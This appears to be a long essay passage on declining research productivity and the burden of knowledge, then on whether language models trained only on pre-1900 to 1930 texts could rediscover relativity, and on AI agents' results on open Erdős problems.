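Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, studied a restriction on the use of human gene sequences. The publicly funded Human Genome Project posted each sequence online within 24 hours. Celera, a competing private company, published its own draft of the genome in 2001. For up to two years, Celera was the only source for 1,682 of about 28,000 human genes. University scientists could read these sequences free for non-commercial work, but any firm that wanted to sell a product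 based on one had to negotiate a licence.

By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene and 2.1 on each public gene sequenced in the same year. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3 per cent of the Celera genes and 5.4 per cent of the public ones. Part of this gap arose because the public project had deliberately started with genes of known medical value. Williams therefore also compared Celera genes with each other. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them again in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier research gave no sign that the project had chosen the more promising ones first.

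The number of papers on each group of genes increased in the year the group became free to use. The group released later soon had as many new papers a year as the other, but knowledge of what its genes do remained about a year behind through the end of the data. Across all her tests, Williams estimates a loss of 20 to 30 per cent in later research and products. She adds that Celera's entry may have sped up the sequencing of the whole genome, which would count in its favour.

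Gene patents seem to have done much less harm. In 2019 Bhaven Sampat and Williams compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in rejected ones. They also used differences in leniency among patent examiners, which make approval partly a matter of luck. They found no important effect on later research or products with either method. This may be because a patent application makes the sequence public and university scientists often ignore patents, whereas Celera attached conditions to the use of the data itself.

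### The burden of knowledge

A researcher with access to everything still has to learn it. In 2009 Benjamin Jones, a different economist from Charles Jones, published a model of what happens as the amount to learn grows. In simplified form,

training time = breadth × depth

where breadth is the number of topics a person masters and depth is the time needed to reach the limit of what anyone knows about each. Suppose an invention draws on four topics, each of which takes two years to learn. One person can prepare for it in eight years. If the depth doubles, that person must train for 16 years, or train for eight and master only two of the topics. In the second case the invention needs two people.

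Jones tested the model on American patents from 1975 to 1999. The age at which inventors obtained their first patent rose by about 0.6 years a decade. Teams grew by about 17 per cent a decade, and inventors became less likely to change fields between one patent and the next. As the model predicts, teams were larger and inventors more specialised in fields with more accumulated knowledge, but the age at first patent was much the same in every field. Jones argues that few people would choose a field that took ten years longer to enter but offered the same reward, so people in fields with more to learn study narrower subjects instead of studying for longer.

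In separate work on Nobel laureates and famous inventors, Jones estimated that they began producing important ideas at about age 23 at the start of the twentieth century and about 31 at its end. Those who started later did not make up for the delay by producing more in later life. For someone who does original work until 60, starting at 31 instead of 23 shortens the productive career by more than a fifth, from 37 years to 29.

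In 2011, Jones and Bruce Weinberg looked more closely at 525 Nobel laureates. Before 1905, about two-thirds did their prize-winning work before age 40, and about a fifth before 30. By 2000, almost nobody did it before 30, and only 19 per cent of the physicists did it before 40. Nobel prizes go only to the living, and some scientists who do great work late in life die before they can receive one. This should make laureates look younger at the time of their work than great scientists in general, so it can't explain the rise in age.

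In the early twentieth century, physicists began doing their prize-winning work at younger ages. The share who did it by 30 peaked at 31 per cent in 1923, and the share who did it by 40 peaked at 78 per cent in 1934. Quantum mechanics was advancing quickly in these years. Heisenberg and Dirac were both 23 in 1925, though Schrödinger was 38 when he published his equation. Jones and Weinberg connect the changing ages to the length of training and to the share of theoretical work, which people tend to do at a younger age than experimental work. Because both changed at about the same time, the ages alone do not show how much of the shift came from having less to learn.

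The burden of knowledge is probably too small to account for most of the fall in research productivity. If teams had grown by 17 per cent a decade since the 1930s, and each team still took the same time to produce an invention, an invention would now need about three and a half times as many people. Shorter careers would raise that to about four and a half times. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity in the American economy fell 41-fold. The four-and-a-half-fold estimate is rough and leaves out the ideas that specialists miss because they know only one subject, which nobody has measured well.

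### Knowledge that nobody has to learn

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about the economics of progress, doubts that the burden explains much. His first objection is that new theories often replace old ones, so nobody needs to learn the old ones. In the fifteenth century, an astronomer could spend a lifetime mastering Ptolemy's system, in which the planets move around the Earth on circles upon circles. After Copernicus put the Sun at the centre, Tabarrok argues, astronomers could make further progress without learning any of Ptolemy's system.

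People who replace a theory usually have to learn the old one first, while those who follow them can skip it. Copernicus still described planetary motion with circles upon circles. Johannes Kepler replaced them with ellipses more than sixty years later, after he had mastered the old methods and worked through Tycho Brahe's measurements of Mars. Students since then have been able to skip Ptolemy. Dirac similarly had to know Hamilton's mechanics before he could translate it into quantum mechanics.

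Simplifying a theory also makes it easier to learn. Heaviside and Hertz reduced Maxwell's twenty equations to a form that a student can learn in weeks. But scientists then use the simpler theory to explain more things, and the amount to learn starts growing again. The laureates' ages fit this pattern. Physics laureates were youngest around the time of the new theory, and their ages rose for the rest of the century.

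Tabarrok's second objection is that people don't need to understand most of what they rely on. Someone can start a software company without knowing how a laptop's processor works, and biologists use electron microscopes they could not build. Specialisation can therefore reduce how much each person has to learn even as total knowledge grows.

This is right for tools that work and that other people maintain, but a tool can be faulty without its users knowing. Biologists treated the contaminated cell lines they got from colleagues as finished products, and most had no way to see that the lines contained the wrong cells. It is also hard to improve a tool without understanding it, so some people still have to learn how each one works.

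Tabarrok's alternative explanation for why scientists are older and teams are larger is that scientific institutions have decayed. Grant committees that prefer established applicants and safe, labour-intensive projects would also have these effects. This is plausible for universities but less convincing for Jones's inventors, most of whom worked for companies that do not depend on such committees. Companies do, however, recruit people whom universities have trained for longer than before.

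### When an eminent scientist dies

Established scientists can also make discovery harder for newcomers. In a 2019 paper, Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied 452 eminent life scientists who had died while still active in research. They compared the small fields each scientist had worked in with similar fields whose leading figure was still alive.

After a leading scientist died, their former collaborators published far less in the field, while outsiders published about 8 per cent more. The outsiders' papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited. This suggests that good ideas had been available all along, but that few outsiders had wanted to pursue them while the leading scientist was alive.

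When they died, few of the scientists were in a position to reject their rivals' papers or grant applications. Outsiders seem to have stayed away mostly because they expected a poor reception. They were also slower to enter fields where the surviving collaborators were close-knit or held influential posts. This cost comes from how scientists treat one another, so in principle they could remove it, unlike the cost that arises because earlier discoveries can't be made again.

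But in an earlier study of the deaths of 112 eminent scientists, Azoulay and other colleagues found that the scientists' co-authors then published 5 to 8 per cent less, after adjusting for quality, and that the decline lasted. The co-authors still had all the published papers, but they had lost someone who could suggest problems, spot mistakes and tell them what was not worth trying.

### What a machine can learn from reading

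A language model, a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text, avoids much of the burden of knowledge. A university has to train every student from the beginning, while a company can train a model once and run thousands of copies. The training text covers more subjects than any person could study, which should make it easier for the model to detect that an equation from one field fits another. This breadth doesn't guarantee that the model understands each subject well.

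Access is still a problem. Georgescu and Narayanamurti report in *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?* that only about 35 per cent of the 170 million publications in one large database are free for anyone to read. Including publishers with known agreements to supply AI companies brings the share to just under half, not counting unauthorised copies online. The wartime evidence suggests that it matters which papers are missing, because scientists suffered most from losing access to a small number of the best papers. An AI model that can't look up anything newer than its training data also lacks recent work, much as a Harvard chemist did while waiting for German journals in 1917.

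An AI model has no career that offending an eminent scientist could damage, but it was trained on papers that established scientists wrote and reviewed, so it may have absorbed their assumptions. If its ideas require money, equipment or a journal's approval, the same committees that judge other newcomers' ideas will also judge them.

Other knowledge never reached the papers. Georgescu, a physicist who studies the history of computing, and Narayanamurti, a Harvard physicist and engineer, compare the published literature to the tip of an iceberg. The rest includes laboratory notebooks, manuals and technical reports, which outsiders can rarely search. It also includes what philosophers call tacit knowledge, the skills and judgements that people learn by practice or from colleagues and may be unable to put into words. A scientist told the sociologist Harry Collins that an article contains enough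 to show that its authors did something, but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

Collins's best-known example concerns sapphire, which physicists were considering for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. A group in Moscow reported that its sapphire crystals kept vibrating for an exceptionally long time after being struck. For about twenty years nobody in the West could repeat the measurement, and some doubted it. A team in Glasgow succeeded in 1999, after members of each group had spent time in the other's laboratory. Success depended partly on giving the thread that held the crystal a very thin coat of grease, which one of the Russians sometimes applied by drawing the thread across his skin.

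Some of this knowledge is unwritten only because nobody took the trouble to record it. Georgescu and Narayanamurti suggest that AI tools could collect it from electronic notebooks, and one scientific journal already publishes films of experiments. But watching a procedure doesn't make someone able to do it, and they expect robots will have to practise in a laboratory as doctoral students do. Research groups also have a reason to keep some skills to themselves, because skills their rivals lack give them an advantage.

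Failures are easier to describe than skills, but scientists seldom publish them. Suppose there are twenty plausible ways to make a material, only one of which works, and other laboratories have already tried fifteen without success. A researcher who knows about those attempts will need three tries on average, while someone who has read only the published papers will need ten or eleven. A machine that proposes experiments from the literature also lacks the unpublished results, so it may repeat the same failures, and do so faster than any person could.

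Georgescu and Narayanamurti propose measuring how much is lost by leaving out failures. They would train one model on what worked in a field and another on the failures as well, then give both the same test. In a related 2016 study, chemists at Haverford College in Pennsylvania trained a much simpler program on old notebooks that included failed reactions, then used it to choose conditions for making new crystals. It succeeded 89 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for the chemists' own judgement. They did not compare it with a program trained only on successes, so the result shows that old failures can be useful data but not how much they add.

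Missing knowledge should matter least in mathematics, because a published proof is meant to contain every step a reader needs to check it. But even mathematicians rarely publish their failed approaches.

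## Language models trained only on old texts

Physicists had published most of the mathematics of special relativity before Einstein finished the theory, and Riemann's geometry was nearly sixty years old when Einstein used it to describe gravity. A machine that had read everything might have found both theories sooner. Researchers have begun to test this idea with language models trained only on texts written before a chosen date. If such a model works out a later theory, then people already had enough knowledge to reach it and only needed to do more thinking.

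### Three frames of a falling apple

The boldest claim of this kind predates these models. In his 2008 short story "That Alien Message", the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would have thought of general relativity as a hypothesis by the time it saw the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. A computational physicist who blogs as titotal argues against this claim at length.

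Yudkowsky's claim depends on two ideas: the laws of physics are short when written in suitable mathematics, and an ideal reasoner favours short hypotheses. One common way to make this precise gives a hypothesis that takes K bits to write as a computer program a starting weight of 2^−K. Evidence then changes the odds between two hypotheses A and B by Bayes's rule:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the data if A is true / probability of the data if B is true)

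Suppose Newton's law takes 1,000 bits to state and general relativity takes 1,050. The starting odds then favour Newton's law by 2^50 to one, or about 10^15 to one. Three frames of ordinary video cover a fifteenth of a second, in which an apple dropped from rest falls about two centimetres. Relativity changes that distance by roughly one part in a billion, or less than the width of an atom. Both theories therefore predict the same pixels, so the video doesn't change the odds.

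titotal argues that the frames don't even favour Newton's law over simpler ideas. Two apples fall side by side and don't visibly move towards each other, which looks like evidence against attraction between masses. If they weigh 0.1 kilograms each and hang half a metre apart, gravity moves each of them about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, and a breeze moves them far more. (titotal's own figure is ten times smaller because of an arithmetical slip, which doesn't affect the argument.) To explain the fall by Newton's law, the machine would have to assume an unseen object about 10^25 times heavier than an apple. It could more easily suppose that the ground pulls on everything equally, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship.

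Other readers defended Yudkowsky, arguing that Newton's law looks simpler to people because they learn flat geometry at school, and that a mind equally familiar with curved geometry might find Einstein's equations just as short. They also pointed out that a few frames hold megabytes of data, while the basic laws of physics might fit in a kilobyte. But most of those megabytes describe one particular scene. To explain the pixels, the machine also has to work out that there is a camera, a planet and a piece of fruit, which together take far longer to describe than the law of gravity.

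The spaceship hypothesis supports Yudkowsky's argument more than his critic intended, because a reasoner who notices that no such video could distinguish a spaceship from a planet has found part of the equivalence principle. A list of every short mathematical theory would include general relativity, but no physical machine could go through it all, since there are about 10^301 programs of 1,000 bits. Three frames would also give the machine no reason to pick general relativity from the list.

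Which theories count as simple also depends on what people already know. *The Coherence Principle* (2026) proposes giving more initial weight to theories consistent with principles physicists have already confirmed. This method strongly disfavours general relativity given the principles of 1900 but favours it given those of 1915, partly because the theory explains why inertial and gravitational mass are equal. The reconstruction was made with hindsight, but it suggests that the machine would learn more from books than from webcam footage.

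### The 1911 test

According to *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in early 2026 to give an AI system everything known before 1911 and see whether it could produce general relativity on its own, as Einstein did in 1915.

The cutoff date determines how much of a discovery is left for the model to make. A model trained on texts up to 1911 could draw on the equivalence principle, which Einstein published in 1907, as well as special relativity, Riemann's geometry and the unexplained 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's orbit. To reach general relativity, it would still have to describe gravity as curved space and time and find the right equations, which was slow, difficult work. Testing whether a model could come up with the equivalence principle itself, which Einstein called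 the happiest thought of his life, would require a 1906 cutoff.

A formal version, the Einstein Test, appeared in a computing journal in May 2026. A committee would choose a past breakthrough that the system has not seen and assemble the knowledge that preceded it. The testers would tell the system which problems puzzled scientists at the time, then act as its research assistants, supplying the result of any experiment it asked for that was possible in the period. The system would pass if its theory was formally equivalent to the historical one or better.

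Allowing experiments partly answers titotal's objection that even a perfect reasoner needs observations suited to the question. The proposers also recognise that the testers' explanation of the unsolved problems could guide the system towards the answer. In 1907 few physicists thought Newton's gravity urgently needed replacing, so just asking for a new theory of gravity would be a large hint.

### Models that stop in 1900, 1913 and 1930

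*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling a modern language model to forget everything after a given date does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly connected to the question. Otherwise, telling a model to forget everything after 1911 would be the easiest way to run the test.

An experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much a model can depend on recognising the answer. The experimenters gave a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model pairs of rival explanations, such as relativity and Lorentz's ether theory, and asked which one reinterpreted the evidence. The model was right 87 per cent of the time when it saw the real names, but only 48 per cent when the experimenters had changed them, no better than guessing. It still always got relativity right, because it could recognise the formula 1/√(1 − v²)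 whatever the symbols were called.

A more reliable method is to train a model from scratch on old texts. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) calls such a model a "vintage" language model, Owain Evans's term.

Michael Hla built GPT-1900, a language model with 3.3 billion parameters, to see whether it could arrive at quantum theory and relativity. He trained it on about 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) published before 1900. *Pre-1900 Corpus*, his description of the training texts, lists each document's year and source, with a score for how well a computer had transcribed it. One newspaper in the corpus, from Lewistown, Montana, ran from 1886 to 1946, so the date filter has to use the date of each issue, and a single wrong date could let in later news.

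Hla described the results of famous experiments to the model and asked what they implied. Its better answers included statements that light is made up of definite quantities of energy and that gravity and acceleration are equivalent within a small region. He judged that the model was too small to reason properly.

A model could have assembled both answers, which resemble twentieth-century discoveries, from much older books. Newton thought light consisted of particles, and Planck and Einstein added the formula for each packet's energy, E = hf. Newton also pointed out in the *Principia* that bodies accelerating equally in the same direction move relative to one another as if they weren't accelerating. Einstein extended this from moving bodies to everything else, including light and clocks. Hla's results would be stronger evidence of rediscovery if the model had derived a formula or predicted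 a number. He also helped the model by choosing the right experiments to include in his prompts.

Two larger models followed GPT-1900. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, whose cutoff is close to the one Hassabis proposed. Levine and colleagues trained Talkie on text published before 1931. Luo and colleagues gave all three models multiple-choice questions from school science tests, on which guessing would score about 25 per cent. For comparison, they also tested Qwen3-4B, a modern model about the same size as GPT-1900.

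| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Tokens of text | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1899 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | 37% | 24% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion | 43% | 28% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 56% | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 36 trillion | 77% | 52% |

Some of the questions are about things nobody knew in 1900, but we can't use a model that does no better than guessing on the harder ones to find out whether relativity was already implicit in the physics of 1899. Qwen3-4B, the modern model, was trained on about 1,600 times as much text as GPT-1900, and there may not be enough surviving old text to close the gap. Levine and colleagues think they could collect well over a trillion tokens, which would be only a few per cent of Qwen3-4B's training text.

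### What Talkie can do

The 1911 test won't work on Talkie, because Talkie's training data includes texts about general relativity. Levine and colleagues suggest testing vintage models on later inventions and discoveries instead, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. So far they have mainly measured simpler abilities.

Researchers gave Talkie short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events and measured the probability it assigned to the words. This probability fell for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The researchers also tested whether vintage models could learn Python, a programming language from the 1990s, from a few examples in the prompt. With 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved a few. In one case, Talkie was given a function that encodes a message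 by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. Larger models did somewhat better, but all the correct programs were one line long or small changes to an example.

The most useful comparison was with a "modern twin", a model of the same design trained with the same amount of computing on text from the web. Talkie did about as well as the twin on basic language and arithmetic but worse on knowledge. Removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the overall gap. The rest of the gap may come partly from transcription errors, because computers often misread old print. A model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learns only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raises this to about 70 per cent.

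A vintage model may also have learned less about its own period than a modern one has. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well language models represent the past, the conversational version of Talkie scored 23 on knowledge, while Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98. Talkie did slightly better on whether its writing resembled a human's. If a vintage model failed the 1911 test, the reason might be that it had learned too little of the physics of 1911.

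The available texts make this more likely. Talkie's texts are mostly in English and TypewriterLM's are all in English, but Riemann, Planck and Einstein published in German. TypewriterLM's collection of Royal Society scientific papers provides only 70 million of its 54 billion tokens, or 0.13 per cent, although some of its books also cover science. Losing access to a small number of leading foreign papers cut scientists' output sharply after 1914, and these models also have limited access to such papers.

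### Later knowledge that slips in

Talkie's training texts were meant to be too old to show who was president of the United States in 1936, but it correctly names Franklin Roosevelt. It can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues used a program to remove documents containing anachronisms, but it missed some. Later text can get in when a library misdates a book or a modern editor adds an introduction to an old one. Luo and colleagues also removed web addresses, library stamps and publishers' details from their texts, but they accept that some later material probably remains.

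A leak about Roosevelt is easy to notice, but a single footnote in a reprinted lecture might reveal enough physics to spoil a test of whether a model can invent relativity. Testers would have to search the training texts for anything that resembles the answer, including early statements of it in different words.

Teaching the model to hold a conversation can also introduce modern ideas. Levine and colleagues began Talkie's conversational training with old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopaedias. They then used Claude, a modern model made by Anthropic, to rate Talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it. After this training, an earlier version of Talkie answered in the style of a modern web list. Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM. They took its example answers from documents written before 1914 and allowed only words from the source passage, plus a short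 list of common words such as "the". But modern models helped write some of the questions and choose the examples.

A test of rediscovery also needs someone to judge the answers. A judge who knows relativity can easily read it into a vague sentence, or keep prompting the model until it produces something close. The tester could reduce this risk by fixing the prompts and scoring rules beforehand, and by mixing in answers from models that were given false experimental results. If the judges found relativity in those answers too, finding it in the others would be weak evidence of rediscovery.

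### The dispute over the "jump"

Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that current language models could not invent general relativity even with good data. Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction works out what follows from a rule, induction finds a rule that fits many cases, and abduction invents an explanation for a surprising fact.

Zahavy thinks induction was not enough because Einstein had almost no errors to learn from. Newton's law fitted nearly every observation, and a program looking for the most compact description of the data might have kept it and added Vulcan. Deduction was not enough either, because it needs assumptions to start from. He accepts that a modern model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the equations of general relativity, and could even catch the mistake that misled Einstein and Grossmann. But he argues that Einstein reached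 the equivalence principle by imagining what a falling person would feel, and that a model that has only read about falling can't do this. He proposes connecting language models to simulated worlds where they could, for example, cut the cable of a lift and see what happens.

If Zahavy is right, a model could pass the 1911 test without making the jump, because the equivalence principle would be in its training texts.

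Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, reply that Planck introduced energy steps in 1900 without imagining any bodily sensation. He worked with formulas and a method of counting arrangements that he reluctantly borrowed from Ludwig Boltzmann. This is a good counterexample to the claim that new principles must come from physical experience. But their statement that Planck had no data pointing to his idea is misleading, because he already had a formula that fitted the measurements.

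They propose that a system will give up a rule only if it suffers a physical penalty for being wrong, and that language models suffer none. It is hard to see what penalty they could mean in Planck's case. His brain used no more energy when he believed the old theory than when he believed the new one. A scientist's worry about being wrong is a motive, which developers can imitate by rewarding a program for correct predictions.

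Balani and Panda also report the counterargument that general relativity can be reached largely by deduction. The physicist Richard Feynman later derived Einstein's equations from special relativity and quantum field theory by treating gravity as an exchange of particles. The theory can therefore be found without imagining falling, but Feynman's derivation relies on quantum field theory, which did not exist in 1911.

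The equivalence principle had more published precedent than Zahavy suggests. By 1911 experiments had shown inertial and gravitational mass to be equal to about one part in a billion, and Newton's remark about accelerating bodies was more than two centuries old. A program that searched the literature for unexplained exact coincidences could have found this one. It would then have had to select this coincidence as worth years of work.

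Shalyt and colleagues think new ideas are easy to produce and the hard part is judging which ones are worth the effort. They divide discoveries in physics into new solutions, new laws, and new principles or mathematical frameworks, and they find no case of an AI system making the last kind. They don't blame a lack of creativity, since AI systems have already produced surprising results in mathematics. Physicists rarely write down how they decide that an idea is worth years of work, such as the decade or so Einstein spent on relativity, so models have few examples to learn from. Developers also train models to give answers that most people find sensible, whereas a new principle usually looks wrong to most experts at first.

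This diagnosis is more convincing than Zahavy's, and developers can test it. Shalyt and colleagues suggest giving models algebra software so that the models can adopt temporary axioms, work out the consequences and drop the axioms that lead to contradictions. The lack of an AI-made principle so far is weak evidence of a permanent limit, because physicists have found only a few in each century and language models have been capable of serious mathematics for only a few years. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) calls the limit "debated" because laboratories have confirmed some predictions from an AI system called Co-Scientist. But Zhang notes that Co-Scientist works within a framework that people established, so its successes don't settle the matter.

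### Invented worlds

A model can't have seen the answer in training if the laws are invented. Zhang tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on three imaginary worlds described in everyday language. In one, force produces speed instead of acceleration (F = mv). A steady push that moves a cart one metre from rest in the first second moves it three metres in three seconds in that world, but nine in ours. Another world follows Aristotle's mechanics, which appears in the models' training data mostly in texts that criticise it. The third, Decay World, has invented laws in four areas of physics.

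A model first read ten to twelve observations and proposed rules to explain them. In a second session it turned the rules into precise statements, and in a third it used them to make numerical predictions about new situations. A run passed only if all three steps were correct. Two language models judged each step, and a person checked the cases where they disagreed too often.

The models passed 6 of 15 runs in the F = mv world, 6 of 15 in Aristotle's and none of 15 in Decay World. Zero passes in 15 runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 20 per cent, and newer models may do better. In Decay World the models nearly always predicted the right direction of change, but they often got the size wrong because they reverted to the formulas of real physics. When Zhang asked them to review their own work, they reported no mistake in at least two-thirds of the runs that contained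 one.

These results show that inherited knowledge can hinder a machine as well as help it. The models had learned real physics so thoroughly that they applied it even where they had been told of different behaviour, much as physicists went on using the ether after it stopped being useful. A vintage model has fewer modern habits to suppress, but too little knowledge to make much progress.

Discovery in an invented world is still easier than real discovery in one respect, because someone has already selected a dozen relevant observations and knows that a simple rule explains them. Einstein had to decide that falling bodies were relevant and that Mercury's orbit was not the place to start.

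### What a pass or a failure would show

Present vintage models are so weak that a failure by any of them would show very little. Testers could make a failure more informative by starting with easier problems from the same period. For example, they could give a model with an 1845 cutoff the observations of Uranus and ask it to explain them. Finding Neptune required a long calculation but no new physical law. If the model can't do that, its failure to invent relativity isn't evidence about whether it can make conceptual leaps.

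Testers should also include cases in which the reasonable answer was wrong. A model with an 1860 cutoff that attributed oddities in Mercury's orbit to an unseen planet would have reasoned as well as Le Verrier. If it proposed curved space and time instead, testers should first suspect that later texts had leaked into its training data.

Machines might find hidden laws in artificial worlds and rediscover old theories from old texts, but still find no new theory of comparable importance. Shalyt and colleagues point out that this result would be informative about physics, because it could mean that the remaining laws of nature are too complicated to guess, or impossible to test with the instruments people can build.

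A clean pass on the 1911 test would show that the knowledge of 1911 was enough to produce general relativity and that a machine could do the remaining thinking, but not that physics today needs only more thinking. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström had a rival theory of gravity that also agreed with special relativity, but it predicted that Mercury's orbit would turn slightly in the wrong direction. Astronomers had measured that orbit decades earlier, so physicists could choose between his theory and Einstein's without building anything new. Physicists looking for a quantum theory of gravity have no comparable measurement. A machine that passed the 1911 test could give them many more theories, but they would still need an observation that could distinguish between those theories.

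## AI systems on open problems in mathematics and AI research

Testing AI systems on unsolved problems avoids the main weakness of the 1911 test, because no training text can contain the full answer. In mathematics, checking a proof also requires no physical observations or experiments, and a computer can do it if the proof is written in a suitable formal language. Results in AI research are almost as easy to check, since a program can change another program and measure the effect within minutes. If AI systems can revive a field in which people have already made the easy discoveries, the first signs should appear in these two subjects.

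### The apple-picking model

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent (a system that works through a long task on its own) with a robot that helps people pick apples. The robot is quick and cheap but reaches only the lower branches. Cunningham and Shetty work at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

Let h be the share of undiscovered results that agents can reach. People can reach all of them, but more slowly. The share that nobody has found yet is

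remaining = h · e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − h) · e^(−r_H x_H)

- x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on humans and on agents.
- r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds results per unit of spending.

The first term covers the easier problems, which both people and AI systems can solve, and the second covers the harder ones, which only people can solve. Each extra unit of spending lets either group solve a fixed fraction of the remaining problems it is capable of solving, so returns diminish for both.

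Suppose h is 0.5, the human rate is 1 and the agents' rate is 10. At the start, money spent on agents finds results five times as fast as money spent on people, because agents are ten times as fast on half of the results. Their advantage shrinks as they clear the lower branches, and it disappears when agent spending reaches

(1/r_A) · ln[ h(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − h) r_H) ] = (1/10) · ln 9 = 0.22

By then the agents have found 44 per cent of the results, and people given the same money would have found only 20 per cent, but the next unit of money is better spent on people.

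Spending on agents alone would never bring the figure below 50 per cent, a point that people working alone would pass after 0.69 units of research. However much anyone spends on these agents, they can therefore never be worth more than a one-off 0.69 units of human research. The general limit is ln(1/(1 − h)), which is 2.3 units at h = 0.9. In Jones's equation, a tenfold rise in research effort makes knowledge arrive ten times faster for at least a while. With these agents, progress jumps and then returns to the human rate until a better AI system raises h and causes another jump.

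From evidence available by March 2026, Cunningham and Shetty estimated that agents could improve a well-studied algorithm by about as much as a professional does in a week, though elsewhere in the same note they say a month. Running the agent twice does not give two weeks' worth of improvement, because the first run has already made the easier improvements.

The model probably overestimates what agents can do in mature fields. It assumes that people find low and high apples at the same rate, so the share of remaining apples that agents can reach never changes. If agents and people find the same things easy, people will already have taken most of the low apples. Agents are worth paying for only if h · r_A is greater than r_H, so agents working at ten times human speed need an h above 0.1.

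### Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems before he died in 1996. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester (not the economist Bloom in the earlier section), lists 1,217 of them on a website. In August 2026, 652 of those were open.

Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who said that AI had been good at "knocking off the easiest of the problems". It had helped to solve about fifty, and some six hundred remained. He compared AI tools to machines that can jump two metres and so reach the tops of the lowest walls. Mathematicians usually make partial progress that others can build on, whereas the tools either solved a problem outright or produced little of use to anyone else working on it.

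Some of the open problems that AI has solved were easy and had stayed open because nobody had tried them. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), Thomas Bloom writes that many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to familiar methods. To measure progress on harder problems, he chose 68 that he thought were difficult and important enough for a solution to merit a paper in a leading journal. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

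Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave five models one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, at a cost of $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. Astra's failed attempts had nearly twice the intended budget because OpenAI had not yet published its prices and Epoch AI had assumed lower ones.

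Epoch then tried again with larger budgets and other changes to the set-up, and Astra solved three more.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

These results look much like the apple-picking model. Astra solved two problems on every attempt and never solved most of the others. If every attempt had the same small chance of success on every problem, successes would be scattered across the list, and six out of six on one problem would be close to impossible. The limit is not perfectly sharp, because Astra solved the other three problems on only some attempts. The 172 failures also don't prove that the rest were out of reach, since Astra would fail three times in a row about 30 per cent of the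 time on a problem it solves one time in three.

Returns also fell. The fixed-budget run cost about $20,000, or roughly $10,000 per solution, including failures. All the attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per solution, although some of that was spent solving the same problems again. Even $44,000 is less than a year's salary for most mathematicians.

Problem 1, from 1931, is one of Erdős's oldest. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. The problem is to find how small the largest number can be. The set 3, 5, 6 and 7 does slightly better, since its largest number is 7 instead of 8. Doubling each time gives a largest number of 0.5 × 2^n, and mathematicians had reduced the 0.5 to about 0.22. Erdős believed that this fraction could not fall below some fixed limit above zero. Astra disproved this by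 showing that the fraction can be as small as anyone likes for large enough sets.

The score may understate what Astra can do, because a model can find an argument and still fail to write it in Lean. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. The written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the proof relied on.

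By 29 October, people and machines had solved 17 of the 68 problems, including Astra's five, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a stronger OpenAI model. This fits the prediction of a jump with each new generation of models, but also shows how quickly an estimate of h goes out of date.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. Most results took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use, the company's most expensive public service.

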